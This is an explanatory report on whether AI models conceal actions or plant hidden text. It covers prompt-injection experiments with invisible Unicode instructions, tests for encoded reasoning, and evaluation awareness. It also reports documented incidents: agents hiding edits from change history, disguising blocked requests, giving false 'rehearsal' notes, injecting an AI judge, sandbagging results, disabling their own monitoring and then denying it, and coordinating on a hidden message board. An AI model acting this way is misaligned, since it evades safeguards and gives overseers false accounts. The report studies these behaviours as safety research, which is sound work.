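Most of Anthropic's six pathways would require people to miss something, though Anthropic does not list hidden text as a separate pathway. When a model does poor safety research on purpose, its failures can look like innocent errors, so a display that showed reviewers all the text would hardly help. Anthropic mentions that a model undermining experiments or weakening code might also offer engineers harmless explanations for anything suspicious. Those explanations would be false accounts in plain language, which fits the view that a misaligned model has more use for persuasion than for unusual characters.

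In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, adds two pathways, according to a LessWrong commentary, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*. In these, a model undermines research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. The commentary also says that much of the rest of the report depends on the claim that models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining oversight. If they were good at it, the lack of observed plots would be much less reassuring. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment to "low rather than very low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, its published report on the model's tests, behaviour and risks. It did so because the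 incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

### Misaligned or hijacked

An outsider can also turn an agent against its user through prompt injection. That agent may have been trained well and may behave normally again once the planted text is gone. A misaligned model's unwanted aims persist from one task to the next, although they may show only in some situations, and deleting text that the model reads will not remove them.

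*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) offers conditions that help distinguish a misaligned model's position from an attacker's. One is that every action must trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. An agent breaks this condition if a user asks it to summarise an email and it obeys a command inside the email to forward files. Another is that the agent's decisions must follow from objectives aligned with the user's. The paper is about untrusted data, but a misaligned model would also violate this second condition, even if every instruction it received came from an authenticated user.

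In practice the categories can overlap. An outsider who corrupts a model's training data produces a model with lasting unwanted aims. Anthropic thinks its monitoring would be somewhat less effective in such a case, because a competent adversary could give the model knowledge it would otherwise lack. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, worry that a person with unauthorised access, or a user who accidentally supplies misleading material, could trigger harmful behaviour that the model then disguises.

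A reviewer at an approval prompt can rarely tell whether an action originated with an attacker or with the model, but some defences don't depend on the difference. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a gate between the agent and the systems it acts on. The gate puts each proposed action into a standard form and lets it run only if the action and its effects are authorised. If a user has allowed an agent to delete files in one folder and its command names two, the gate can block the command without determining whether a web page suggested the second folder or the agent chose it. An approval prompt that shows the exact command, copied from the data that the computer will execute, also works regardless of where the command originated.

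A permission gate can block actions that exceed the agent's authority, whether an attacker or the model's own aims caused them. But it will let through poor code that a model deliberately writes in a file it may edit. Other defences depend on the cause. Filtering incoming web pages can stop an attacker from hijacking the model but does nothing about aims the model acquired in training.

The distinction matters most after an incident, when investigators have to decide whether to block a malicious document or stop using the model. They may find the answer in the transcript's tool results, which should contain any instruction that an outsider planted. But if the outsider wrote the instruction in invisible characters, investigators reading the transcript in an ordinary viewer could miss it and blame the model.

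## Experiments on whether models read text people cannot see

A model can act on an invisible instruction that an investigator later misses, but how often this happens varies greatly with the conditions. Researchers have mostly treated it as a security problem, hiding text from people and checking whether a model responds to it.

### Reverse CAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to admit people and keep out programs. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, inverted this idea by using text that models can process and people cannot see. He wrote 30 trivia questions on subjects such as geography, food and astronomy, and added an invisible instruction to each one to give a particular wrong answer. A model counted as complying only if its reply contained that wrong answer and not the correct one.

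Graves hid the instructions with two families of encoding, called zero-width binary and Unicode Tags. He ran each model with and without a tool for executing Python code, and at four levels of help:

- no hint
- a statement that certain invisible characters were present and contained an instruction
- complete rules for decoding them
- complete rules, with a hidden instruction that also told the model to ignore all previous instructions

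Together with a control version that had no hidden text, this made 270 test cases. Five models produced 8,308 outputs.

Without hints or tools, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With tools but no hints, compliance ranged from 0% to 11%. The highest rates, 98% to 100%, came from the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding, when the model had both tools and hints. These rates are a poor guide to how a model responds to hidden text in an ordinary document.

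Averages over all the hidden-text cases fall in between, because three quarters of those cases included a hint:

| Model | Complied without tools | Complied with tools | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 1.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 1.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.18 |

Cohen's h measures the difference between two percentages, giving extra weight to differences near 0% and 100%. For proportions p and q, it is 2 arcsin √p − 2 arcsin √q. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Haiku's rise of 48 points has a higher h than Sonnet's rise of 54 because Haiku started near 0%.

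Tools help because a model can write a short program to decode the characters instead of working them out from the text. Graves calls tool access the dominant factor, but compliance was low without hints, which shows that tools have little effect by themselves. The large effects came from combining tools with hints. Explicit decoding instructions raised compliance by up to 95 percentage points for a single model and encoding.

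The two providers' models also differed in which encoding they followed more often. With tools and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions in zero-width binary and almost none in Unicode Tags. Claude Opus 4 followed all of those in Unicode Tags and between 48% and 68% of those in zero-width binary. Graves suspects the cause is a difference in training data or in how the models split text into tokens, but did not test either explanation.

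Claude Sonnet 4 complied more often when the hidden text told it to ignore previous instructions (59.6%) than when the text made a plain request (43.7%). Graves suggests that the forceful wording may have triggered stronger obedience, but a difference in hints could explain the gap by itself. Every forceful instruction came with full decoding rules, while the average for plain requests includes the cases without hints, where compliance was very low. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 complied less with the forceful wording even though it came with these rules, so they probably do resist it.

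The automatic grading was also imprecise. On control questions, the models' measured accuracy ranged from 62% to 90%, and Graves attributes the lower accuracy with tools to wordy replies that were graded incorrectly. Small differences between conditions are therefore weak evidence.

All five models now have successors. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as retired on June 15, 2026, and Haiku 4.5 as active alongside the newer Haiku 5.5. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o mini on January 14, 2027. It lists no upcoming shutdown for GPT-5.2, but it now directs users of GPT-5.1 to a GPT-6 model.

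### A classroom test with newer models

More recently, Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) studied a tool for teachers that works much like the trap ICML's organisers set for peer reviewers. In *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, they used Unicode Tags to hide an instruction in homework assignments. If a student pasted the assignment into a chatbot, the chatbot was meant to add a reminder about academic honesty and a fixed phrase that the teacher could search for.

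Six of the 13 model configurations never produced the phrase. Versions of Claude, Gemini, Grok and GPT-4 produced it in every trial, with no hint that hidden text was present. This seems to contradict Graves, who found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 almost never complied without hints.

The results probably differ because the tasks did. In Graves's test, a model had to give up a correct answer to follow the hidden instruction, while the classroom chatbots could do the homework and add a line at the end. The classroom researchers also used the chatbots' ordinary websites, which may give models tools that Graves had switched off in half of his runs. They based their ratings partly on vendors' statements and other people's security reports, rather than on measurements alone. Neither study settles the question, but the contrast suggests that Graves's lowest rates don't apply to hidden instructions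 that are easy to follow.

Researchers could not tell from the reply alone why a chatbot ignored the instruction. One Qwen model received the hidden characters and did nothing with them. Aiersilan and colleagues infer that, for the GPT-5 series, OpenAI removes the characters before the model receives the text. Such a filter might also explain why GPT-5.2 ignored Unicode Tags in Graves's study even when it had tools and complete instructions. But Graves accessed the models directly through the developers' programming interfaces, where the same filter may not operate.

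By August 2026, hosted models responded to hidden text in three ways. Grok 4.5 and two Gemini models followed the hidden instruction in all six of their basic trials. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no sign of the instruction in its responses, which is again consistent with a filter. Claude Opus 5 told the user that the message contained hidden characters, summarised what they asked for, and said it had not acted on them.

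In another test, the visible text told the models not to add reminders or extra lines. Grok 4.5 still followed the hidden instruction in five of six trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all six. On Grok's website, the displayed reasoning mentioned conflicting instructions and favoured the invisible text, so a user who opened it would have learned that something was wrong with the prompt. Telling a model instead to ignore instructions inside the pasted material stopped the behaviour in nearly every trial.

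### Noticing a mark without being able to read it

A model can understand text even when invisible characters are mixed into it. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025), researchers inserted several times as many invisible characters as visible ones into school mathematics problems, and many models still solved a notable share of them. Some models first wrote out a clean version of the problem in their reasoning, which was associated with better results.

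Noticing such characters is a separate ability. Hellmeier (2025), in *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods*, studied watermarks, which are marks a text's owner adds to show where it came from. He hid the words "Secret Message" in a passage of dummy Latin using ten published methods, which rely on invisible characters, unusual spaces or lookalike letters. He then asked six models whether each version contained a watermark and told them to answer only yes or no.

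GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right about all ten marked versions and the unmarked original. Claude Sonnet 4 missed only the version that replaced ordinary spaces with similar-looking ones. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and the small European model Teuken 7B did much worse.

These scores are weak evidence about false alarms because only one of the eleven texts was unmarked, so a model that answered yes every time would have got ten right. Hellmeier ran each test once and calls the results a first snapshot. He also told the models what to look for, so the tests did not measure whether they would notice a mark while doing other work.

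Reading the marks was much harder. When Hellmeier named the watermarking method and asked for the hidden words, no model recovered the exact message from any of the ten texts. Gemini came closest with "this is a secret message", but it could have guessed such a predictable phrase. When he supplied the program code for each method, GPT-5 recovered the message from five texts and Gemini from five, counting one answer with different capital letters. Claude Sonnet 4 answered with some version of "Hello World" in seven cases. As in Graves's study, instructions made a large difference, although Hellmeier did not let the models run code.

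A reviewer often needs only to notice suspicious characters, because a model that checks an agent's output can flag them without knowing what they encode.

### From reading hidden text to writing it

In all of these experiments, a person hid the text, and no model was trying to hide anything from its reader. Graves's models complied by including the hidden word in their visible answers, and the classroom chatbots complied by printing a phrase that a teacher could find with an ordinary search. The compliance rates therefore measure how easily someone else's hidden text can steer a model.

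A model that can decode hidden text may also be able to write it, and the chatbots in the peer-review experiments did put lookalike letters in their reviews on request. But a model can have one skill and lack a related one. Hellmeier's best models, for example, noticed every mark but usually failed to read it. Tests of whether models can encode their own reasoning come closer to measuring the ability to write hidden text.

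None of these studies gave a model a reason to conceal anything, so they cannot show whether a model would choose to. They also did not measure whether hidden text gets past a reviewer. Graves assumed that people would not see the characters, and Aiersilan and colleagues left a trial with real students for later work.

Models complied much more often when they had tools, and Graves observed that they typically did so by writing explicit decoding code. He recommends treating such code as suspicious. An agent that used the same tools to produce hidden text would probably leave similar code in its transcript.

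### Unusual characters that models produce by accident

Models also produce odd characters without being asked. The best-known example is the narrow no-break space, which is thinner than an ordinary space and prevents a line break. Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks* reports that Rumi Technologies found these spaces in longer texts from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models and took them for a watermark. OpenAI told Rumi that they were a "quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning".

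Aragon Research finds the placement too systematic to be random. This objection is weak because a habit a model learned in training would also be systematic. However, OpenAI's explanation is second-hand and does not identify what in the training caused the habit.

Users later found the same character in GPT-5's output. On OpenAI's forum, a Mac user named Patrik reported that it appeared in headings, tables and sometimes ordinary sentences. Some Mac programs displayed it so thinly that the text became hard to read. Another user had the same problem and worked around it by telling the model not to use the character. Nobody from OpenAI answered in the thread, but the complaints are evidence against a deliberate attempt to hide something, since users noticed the character because it disrupted the display.

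Other developers' models behave similarly. For *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) collected human and machine-written Kazakh to test programs that detect AI text. Some models switched from Kazakh's Cyrillic alphabet to another script in the middle of a word. Ozaman discarded 60 outputs for this reason, 38 of them from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The machine texts also contained characters that almost never appeared in the human ones, so Ozaman standardised both sets to prevent detectors from relying on those characters.

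People also mix scripts. Latin lookalikes appeared in 5.2% of Ozaman's human passages, all of which predate ChatGPT's release. Ozaman rejects flagging lookalike letters because a program that treated every one as a sign of deception would wrongly flag many honest writers.

The models examined in *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) used eight characters as apostrophes, including accents and the mark for minutes of arc, where people typically use one of two. The researchers noticed only because their searches for words such as "don't" missed some cases. An accidental substitution can therefore hide text from a simple search even though people can read it on the screen.

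Developers deliberately put some patterns in a model's text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that future Claude models will carry a watermark to comply with European law. The watermark uses a secret key to choose between equally suitable words, such as "grey" and "overcast". Readers cannot detect the pattern. The method adds no hidden characters, so a stray invisible character in Claude's output is not part of this watermark, but it could still be a training quirk or something the model copied from a web page.

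An investigator who finds unusual characters in an agent's output needs to know how often the model produces them in ordinary work and whether they encode a message. One narrow space in a heading carries no message, but a long run of invisible characters that decodes into a sentence would be very hard to explain as an accident.

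## What tests and incident reports show about models concealing their actions

Developers' records of their models at work are more relevant to this question than the experiments on hidden characters. In some of the records, a model broke a rule and then had a reason to conceal it, whereas no model in the experiments had anything of its own to conceal. One of the most detailed records is Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

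### Cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely while the company was still training it. Anthropic reports a few dozen significant incidents from this period, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. In most of them, the model recklessly but openly worked around an obstacle, such as a missing password. Anthropic writes that the workarounds its monitoring detected "never attempted to be subtle". But in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, early versions took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal them.

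In one case, the model needed to edit files that it had no permission to change. It found a way around the restriction and made sure that its edits would not appear in the project's change history. The workaround also switched itself off after use. A comment in the code said this would keep later file comparisons clean, and Anthropic accepts that this innocent explanation is technically plausible. Someone reviewing the change history would not have seen the edits, however it was displayed, because they were missing from the history itself. The session transcript still contained the evidence.

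In another case, Anthropic told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted the leaked figure without mentioning that it had seen it, and widened the margin of uncertainty around it, reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

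In the third cover-up, a safeguard stopped the model from starting a process with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the refusal was appropriate, then disguised the request and tried again, but another safeguard blocked it. Anthropic's monitoring found something similar when the software that screens commands was out of service. Mythos Preview sometimes tried, without success, to get its commands past the broken screen by encoding them, so this disguise, like the earlier one, was meant for a program.

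Anthropic also lists a few cases of plain dishonesty. When staff asked early versions to find security flaws in a piece of software, the model occasionally inserted flaws and presented them as if they were already there, though only in isolated test copies. Another early version was told to take only read-only actions, but needed information that it could get only by posting a comment on GitHub. It labeled its command a rehearsal that would post nothing, when the command would in fact have posted the comment. After a safeguard refused the command, the model claimed it had been an accident.

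Of these cases, the false note is the most relevant to human approval. The command and its description were both visible in the same text, so a reviewer who could read the command would have caught the contradiction. Anyone who read only the English description would have approved a different action from the one the agent was about to take.

On fewer than ten occasions, an early version of the model attempted prompt injection itself. An AI judge had repeatedly rejected its work on a coding task, partly for good reasons and partly because of a software error, and the model tried to plant an instruction for the judge. In its reasoning, it called this a prompt injection. Anthropic thinks the attempt would have fooled very few models. It is still an example of a model writing text to steer a machine reader, though a misaligned model would usually have less reason to do this than an outside attacker.

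### How much the low rates tell

Anthropic found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none involved the final version of Mythos Preview. It cautions that the rate could be higher in settings where it is more obvious to the model that a cover-up is possible.

These rates count only the cover-ups that Anthropic's monitoring caught. The true rate is the observed rate divided by the share of cover-ups that monitoring catches. If it caught one in ten, an observed rate of one in a million would mean a true rate of one in 100,000. A company can estimate this share by planting misbehaviour and counting how much the monitoring finds, but planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones. Still, monitoring would have to miss nearly all cover-ups for them to be common.

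Tests before release missed most of this behaviour. Anthropic gave a small group 24 hours to examine Mythos Preview before staff could use it as a coding agent, and the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored everyday work. Anthropic says that rare behaviour shows up only in a large number of transcripts, that automated testers struggle to simulate very long tasks, and that a small group cannot reproduce the variety of real use. It adds that the short deadline encouraged the testers to look for blatant failures.

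Anthropic reports that the final model left out important information much less often than its predecessors and made fewer misleading claims about its own actions. The cover-ups are therefore not typical of how the model reports its work. They come from earlier versions, before Anthropic made some of its later training changes.

### Evidence from inside the model

A misleading comment or a too-wide margin could be a mistake, so Anthropic used two main tools to examine the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. The first, a sparse autoencoder, is a separate network that splits activations into recurring patterns called features. Researchers label each feature by the kind of text that triggers it, such as text about malware or about avoiding suspicion. The second, an activation verbalizer, is a model trained to turn activations into short English descriptions.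 Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can invent details, and regards a concept as well supported only if it comes up consistently.

While the model removed the traces of its permissions workaround, features for strategic manipulation were active, and the verbalizer described the step as "cleanup to avoid detection". Both findings make the innocent comment in the code harder to believe.

The leaked-answer episode gives better evidence because the activations changed as it unfolded. No worrying features were active when the model wrote its over-broad search, which supports the view that it found the answer by accident. Features associated with cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features associated with avoiding suspicion became active while the model was choosing its margin. The lack of worrying features during the search also suggests that the tools don't detect signs of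 guilt everywhere in a suspicious transcript.

A concealment feature might activate only because the model recognises that some code resembles a cover-up, so its activation doesn't prove that the model intends to hide anything. But in the case of the leaked answer, the model also wrote down its motive, so the two kinds of evidence agree.

In one training episode, a model used macros (small programs inside a document) even though the task forbade them, then labeled its code as free of macros. Its written reasoning did not mention a grader, but its activations suggested that it was thinking about how a grader would score the work. Anthropic did not test whether those hidden thoughts influenced what the model did. Anyone could have discovered that the label was false by comparing it with the rest of the code.

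Written reasoning was more useful in a test of AI research skills. Mythos Preview gained access to the correct answers and used them to train an unfairly accurate program. It considered submitting a result with almost no error, reasoned that a human reviewer might suspect cheating, and submitted a less accurate one. However, a comment in the task's code described this way of cheating as an interesting capability to observe, and the model took that as a possible sign that cheating was permitted. Anthropic found the episode by having another Claude model grade 1,000 transcripts and then checking 20 flagged ones by hand.

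### A test for messages hidden in the wording

If a model's reasoning sometimes reveals a cover-up, a misaligned model would benefit from reasoning that looks innocent but carries a second meaning, which researchers call encoded reasoning. For example, a model could store information for later use by choosing between a bulleted and a numbered list. A person could see all the text but could not read the hidden message.

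Anthropic tested for it with a method from earlier work by the researcher Fabien Roger. The test rests on the idea that rewriting a text in other words keeps its ordinary meaning but destroys most codes that depend on exact wording or punctuation. It had four steps:

1. Anthropic collected 9,000 transcripts in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview reasoned its way through mathematics problems without tools.
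2. Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrased the reasoning.
3. Anthropic took the base model, the version from before most of the training that turns a model into an assistant, and trained one copy on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases.
4. Both copies solved problems from an internal mathematics test, with 16 attempts at each problem.

If the original wording had carried useful hidden information, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card, reports that both copies were correct in 86.4% to 86.6% of attempts, compared with 16.3% for a version with empty reasoning. Reasoning raised the score by about 70 percentage points, and paraphrasing it changed the score by only about 0.2 points.

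This is good evidence that the model did not rely on a code to do mathematics, but weaker evidence about concealment, because the test can detect only hidden information that improves the score. A message that did not help with the mathematics, such as a signal to another model, would not have changed either result. The test would also miss a code that survives paraphrasing, perhaps one based on the order of ideas.

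Anthropic used reasoning from an earlier version of the model because the test was expensive, and it expects similar results from the final model. It also points out that a model without a secret code can still leave important thoughts out of its reasoning. The episode with the macros is an example. Such omissions are a greater concern for reviewers than a cipher.

### The models released in autumn 2026

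Mythos Preview now has several successors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, covers one model released in two forms. Fable is for general use, and Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users.

Anthropic monitored the model's outputs inside the company. In fewer than 0.01% of them, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or started other agents with their permission checks disabled. It sometimes got around the filters or checks by overstating what the user had authorised. These actions served the user's task, and Anthropic could not identify a separate goal behind them. In these outputs, Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance, overtly malicious actions, or long-running strategy to deceive people or evade oversight.

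The 0.01% limit is for workarounds, most of which may have been open. It is ten times the figure for cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview, but this doesn't mean that concealment became ten times as common. Anthropic gave the same limit for Mythos Preview's attempts to get around restrictions.

An agent that overstates a user's permission, rather than just exceeding it, gives the person or system checking the action a false reason to allow it. Results on other measures of honesty were mixed. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, which matters to someone reading an agent's closing summary. But it more often followed operators' instructions to state things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low, which matters if the company deploying the agent has told it to keep something from users.

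In control evaluations, Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected and at controlling what its reasoning contains. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

The monitoring result should therefore reassure people a little less than the same result would for a clumsier model. Anthropic had already raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept that rating on September 22. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the new system card and tentatively agrees that the risk remains low, but disputes Anthropic's judgement on a separate threshold for automated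 research.

### Awareness of being tested

Anthropic also runs automated audits, in which one AI model tests another in thousands of invented situations. These audits are informative only if the tested model behaves as it would elsewhere, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's investigators used tools that read activations, and a judge model then scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. On LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the share of transcripts that reached this level:

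| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its audit transcripts as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but behaves as usual in the rest. Its usual rate of misbehaviour is then the audited rate divided by (1 − *a*). If *a* is 43%, the usual rate is about 1.75 times the audited rate, a difference too small to make a very rare behaviour common.

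But Mythos Preview was especially likely to recognise tests that threatened it with shutdown, gave it great freedom in a high-stakes setting, or let it discover wrongdoing during a routine task. These are some of the situations in which researchers most want to know whether a model would hide something. If a model recognised 95% of such tests, the same calculation would multiply the audited rate by 20, and finding no concealment in them would be very weak evidence that the model wouldn't hide its actions outside tests.

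Awareness of being tested can also make a model misbehave more, since it may act more freely if it thinks that nobody real can be hurt. The main complaint in cheema's post is that Anthropic published the 43% with little or no estimate of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, so readers cannot tell which way to adjust the results, or by how much. The criticism is fair because Anthropic had attempted such an estimate before.

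Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with being tested in an early version of Mythos Preview and repeated the audits. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception barely changed, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with the suppression, the model misbehaved less than the older Claude Opus 4.6 did without it. Awareness of being tested therefore does not seem to have hidden much dishonesty in the early Mythos Preview. This finding may not carry over to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's August risk report also lists, as a limit of its assessment, the possibility that models are aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

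Models' awareness of being tested affects records of real work much less. In audits, 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns showed awareness of a test, usually without the model mentioning it. In 465 transcripts of Anthropic's staff using the model to write code, only seven of about 2,700 turns did, or 0.3%. Incidents in ordinary use are therefore valuable evidence, even though nobody designed them as tests.

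### The agent that denied weakening its monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI described two incidents in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's internal safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One of the agents then denied having done so. Zorz notes in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) that both incidents occurred during routine coding tasks and that nobody yet knows the cause.

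OpenAI suggested that this could be a "benign" kind of excessive persistence, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. The suggestion is worth taking seriously because an agent told to get a program working may treat monitoring software like any other component that gets in the way. It could do this without wanting to escape oversight if it misjudges which obstacles it may remove. Anthropic's incidents fit this pattern, since almost all the workarounds it found served the task.

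Persistence explains the weakening better than the later denial, because the agent had already removed the obstacle by the time it denied doing so. The denial could still be innocent if the agent lost track of an earlier step in a long session, or did not regard a change it thought was permitted as "weakening" anything. Researchers could test these explanations by checking how often the same agent wrongly denies actions nobody would mind, such as renaming a file. If it does so as often as it wrongly denies disabling a monitor, poor memory is a good explanation. Concealment becomes more likely if its false denials cluster around actions that would get it into trouble.

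Either way, the person who received the denial got a false account from the agent. The incident was also more serious than most false accounts because the agent had interfered with a system that produces independent records, which reviewers normally use to check what an agent reports. This danger is why Nadella argues that evidence should be kept outside the model's control.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

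OpenAI's best-known incident happened in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI says it was running routine tests of hacking ability, with some safeguards off, on an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but began communicating with one another through an internal software repository. OpenAI regards the break-in as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests.

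Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that some of the agents tried to conceal their actions. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices to form an independent view. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes an unsanctioned "message board" on which the agents coordinated an attack lasting several days.

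The agents on the message board were writing for other agents, which makes the case an important exception to the idea that a misaligned model mostly has people to mislead and no machine to address. They had little need to make the text invisible because no person expected to find a conversation there.

People could have intervened earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on June 27, and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. The Next Web argues that OpenAI and Anthropic discovered their agents' break-outs through manual audits and outside researchers, never through automated detection. The June alert makes "never" too strong, but the criticism is right about the result, because an alert can't stop a breach if nobody acts on it.

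The Next Web was referring to another episode, which OpenAI now calls the "wiki incident". Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that four of the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. Whoever deleted the pages, visitors would no longer have seen the posts on them, though the wiki's history still stored them. Any wiki produces this difference between stored and displayed text when somebody deletes a page.

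The UK AI Security Institute's testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 overstepped its limits, also involved OpenAI's models. OpenAI says the institute allowed internet access so that the agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would, and stresses that this was not ordinary use. The overstepping does not show that the models hid anything from the testers.

### Which way each case misled people

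Sorting the cases by the three ways of being misinformed gives a lopsided result:

| Case | How it could mislead | Likely audience |
|---|---|---|
| Edits missing from the change history | Incomplete account | People reviewing the project |
| Leaked answer with a widened margin | False account | Whoever checked the answer |
| Planted flaws presented as old ones | False account | The user |
| Command with a false "rehearsal" note | False account | Whoever approved the command |
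| Label denying the use of macros | False account | An automated grader |
| Result made less accurate to avoid suspicion | False account | Graders, possibly human |
| Overstated permission from the user | False account | Probably a safeguard |
| Denial of weakening the monitoring | False account | OpenAI |
| Disguised request for permissions | Visible but hard to recognise | A safeguard |
| Encoded commands | Visible but unreadable to most people | An automated filter |
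| Instruction planted for an AI judge | A biased verdict from the judge | An AI model |
| Agents' message board | Text where no reviewer was looking | Other agents |
| Posts on the wiki | Text where no reviewer was looking | Uncertain |
| UK cybersecurity exercise | Overstepping, with no concealment established | None established |

Eight of the fourteen cases are false or incomplete accounts, most of them in ordinary words or numbers. As the companies and reporters describe them, none of the cases involved invisible characters or other text that a reviewer's screen did not show. The encoded commands come closest, but they failed, and Mythos Preview aimed them at a program rather than a person. A person who opened the transcript would have seen a line of gibberish, which would probably have attracted attention.

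The absence of hidden text from this list is some evidence that the models didn't use it. AI models do most of Anthropic's monitoring, and they would usually have received any invisible characters along with the rest of the text, though they may have overlooked some. Most users outside the large developers have no such monitor.

Any concealment that succeeded is missing from the record, and some cases that a company knew about may be missing too. On September 5, one day after the outside researchers published their report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the wiki incident and promised a framework for deciding which misbehaviour it will disclose.

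## How closely people check what agents do

Hiding text helps a misaligned model only if the reviewer would have objected to the same text in plain view, so its value depends on how much reviewers catch when the display is accurate. Suppose a reviewer rejects 14% of harmful commands when the approval prompt shows them in full. Hiding the harmful part perfectly would raise the agent's chance of approval from 86% to 100%. If the reviewer rejected 90% of such commands, hiding it would raise the chance from 10% to 100%.

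### Dangerous commands in plain view

The 14% comes from an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command.

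The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have cared less than they would at work. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change that replaces most approval prompts with an automated check. Even so, if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would still miss about six in ten.

People did much better in a different experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94% of the actions the task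 required. One of the seven overreaching actions was a harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most of these participants allowed. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68%.

Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, more than a third of the actions were overreach, and participants had just answered questions about which actions they would allow. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, had to spot one dangerous command among many routine ones. Neither experiment shows which of these differences mattered most, but Yan's result is good evidence that people don't approve everything.

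Approval rates from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of approval prompts, and the company's August article puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if only one in a hundred deserved rejection. Anthropic's better evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more critically than commands. But part of the gap may come from users rejecting safe plans they dislike, rather than from closer reading.

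According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In those sessions, a misaligned agent wouldn't need to mislead anyone at an approval prompt.

### What developers say about their own checking

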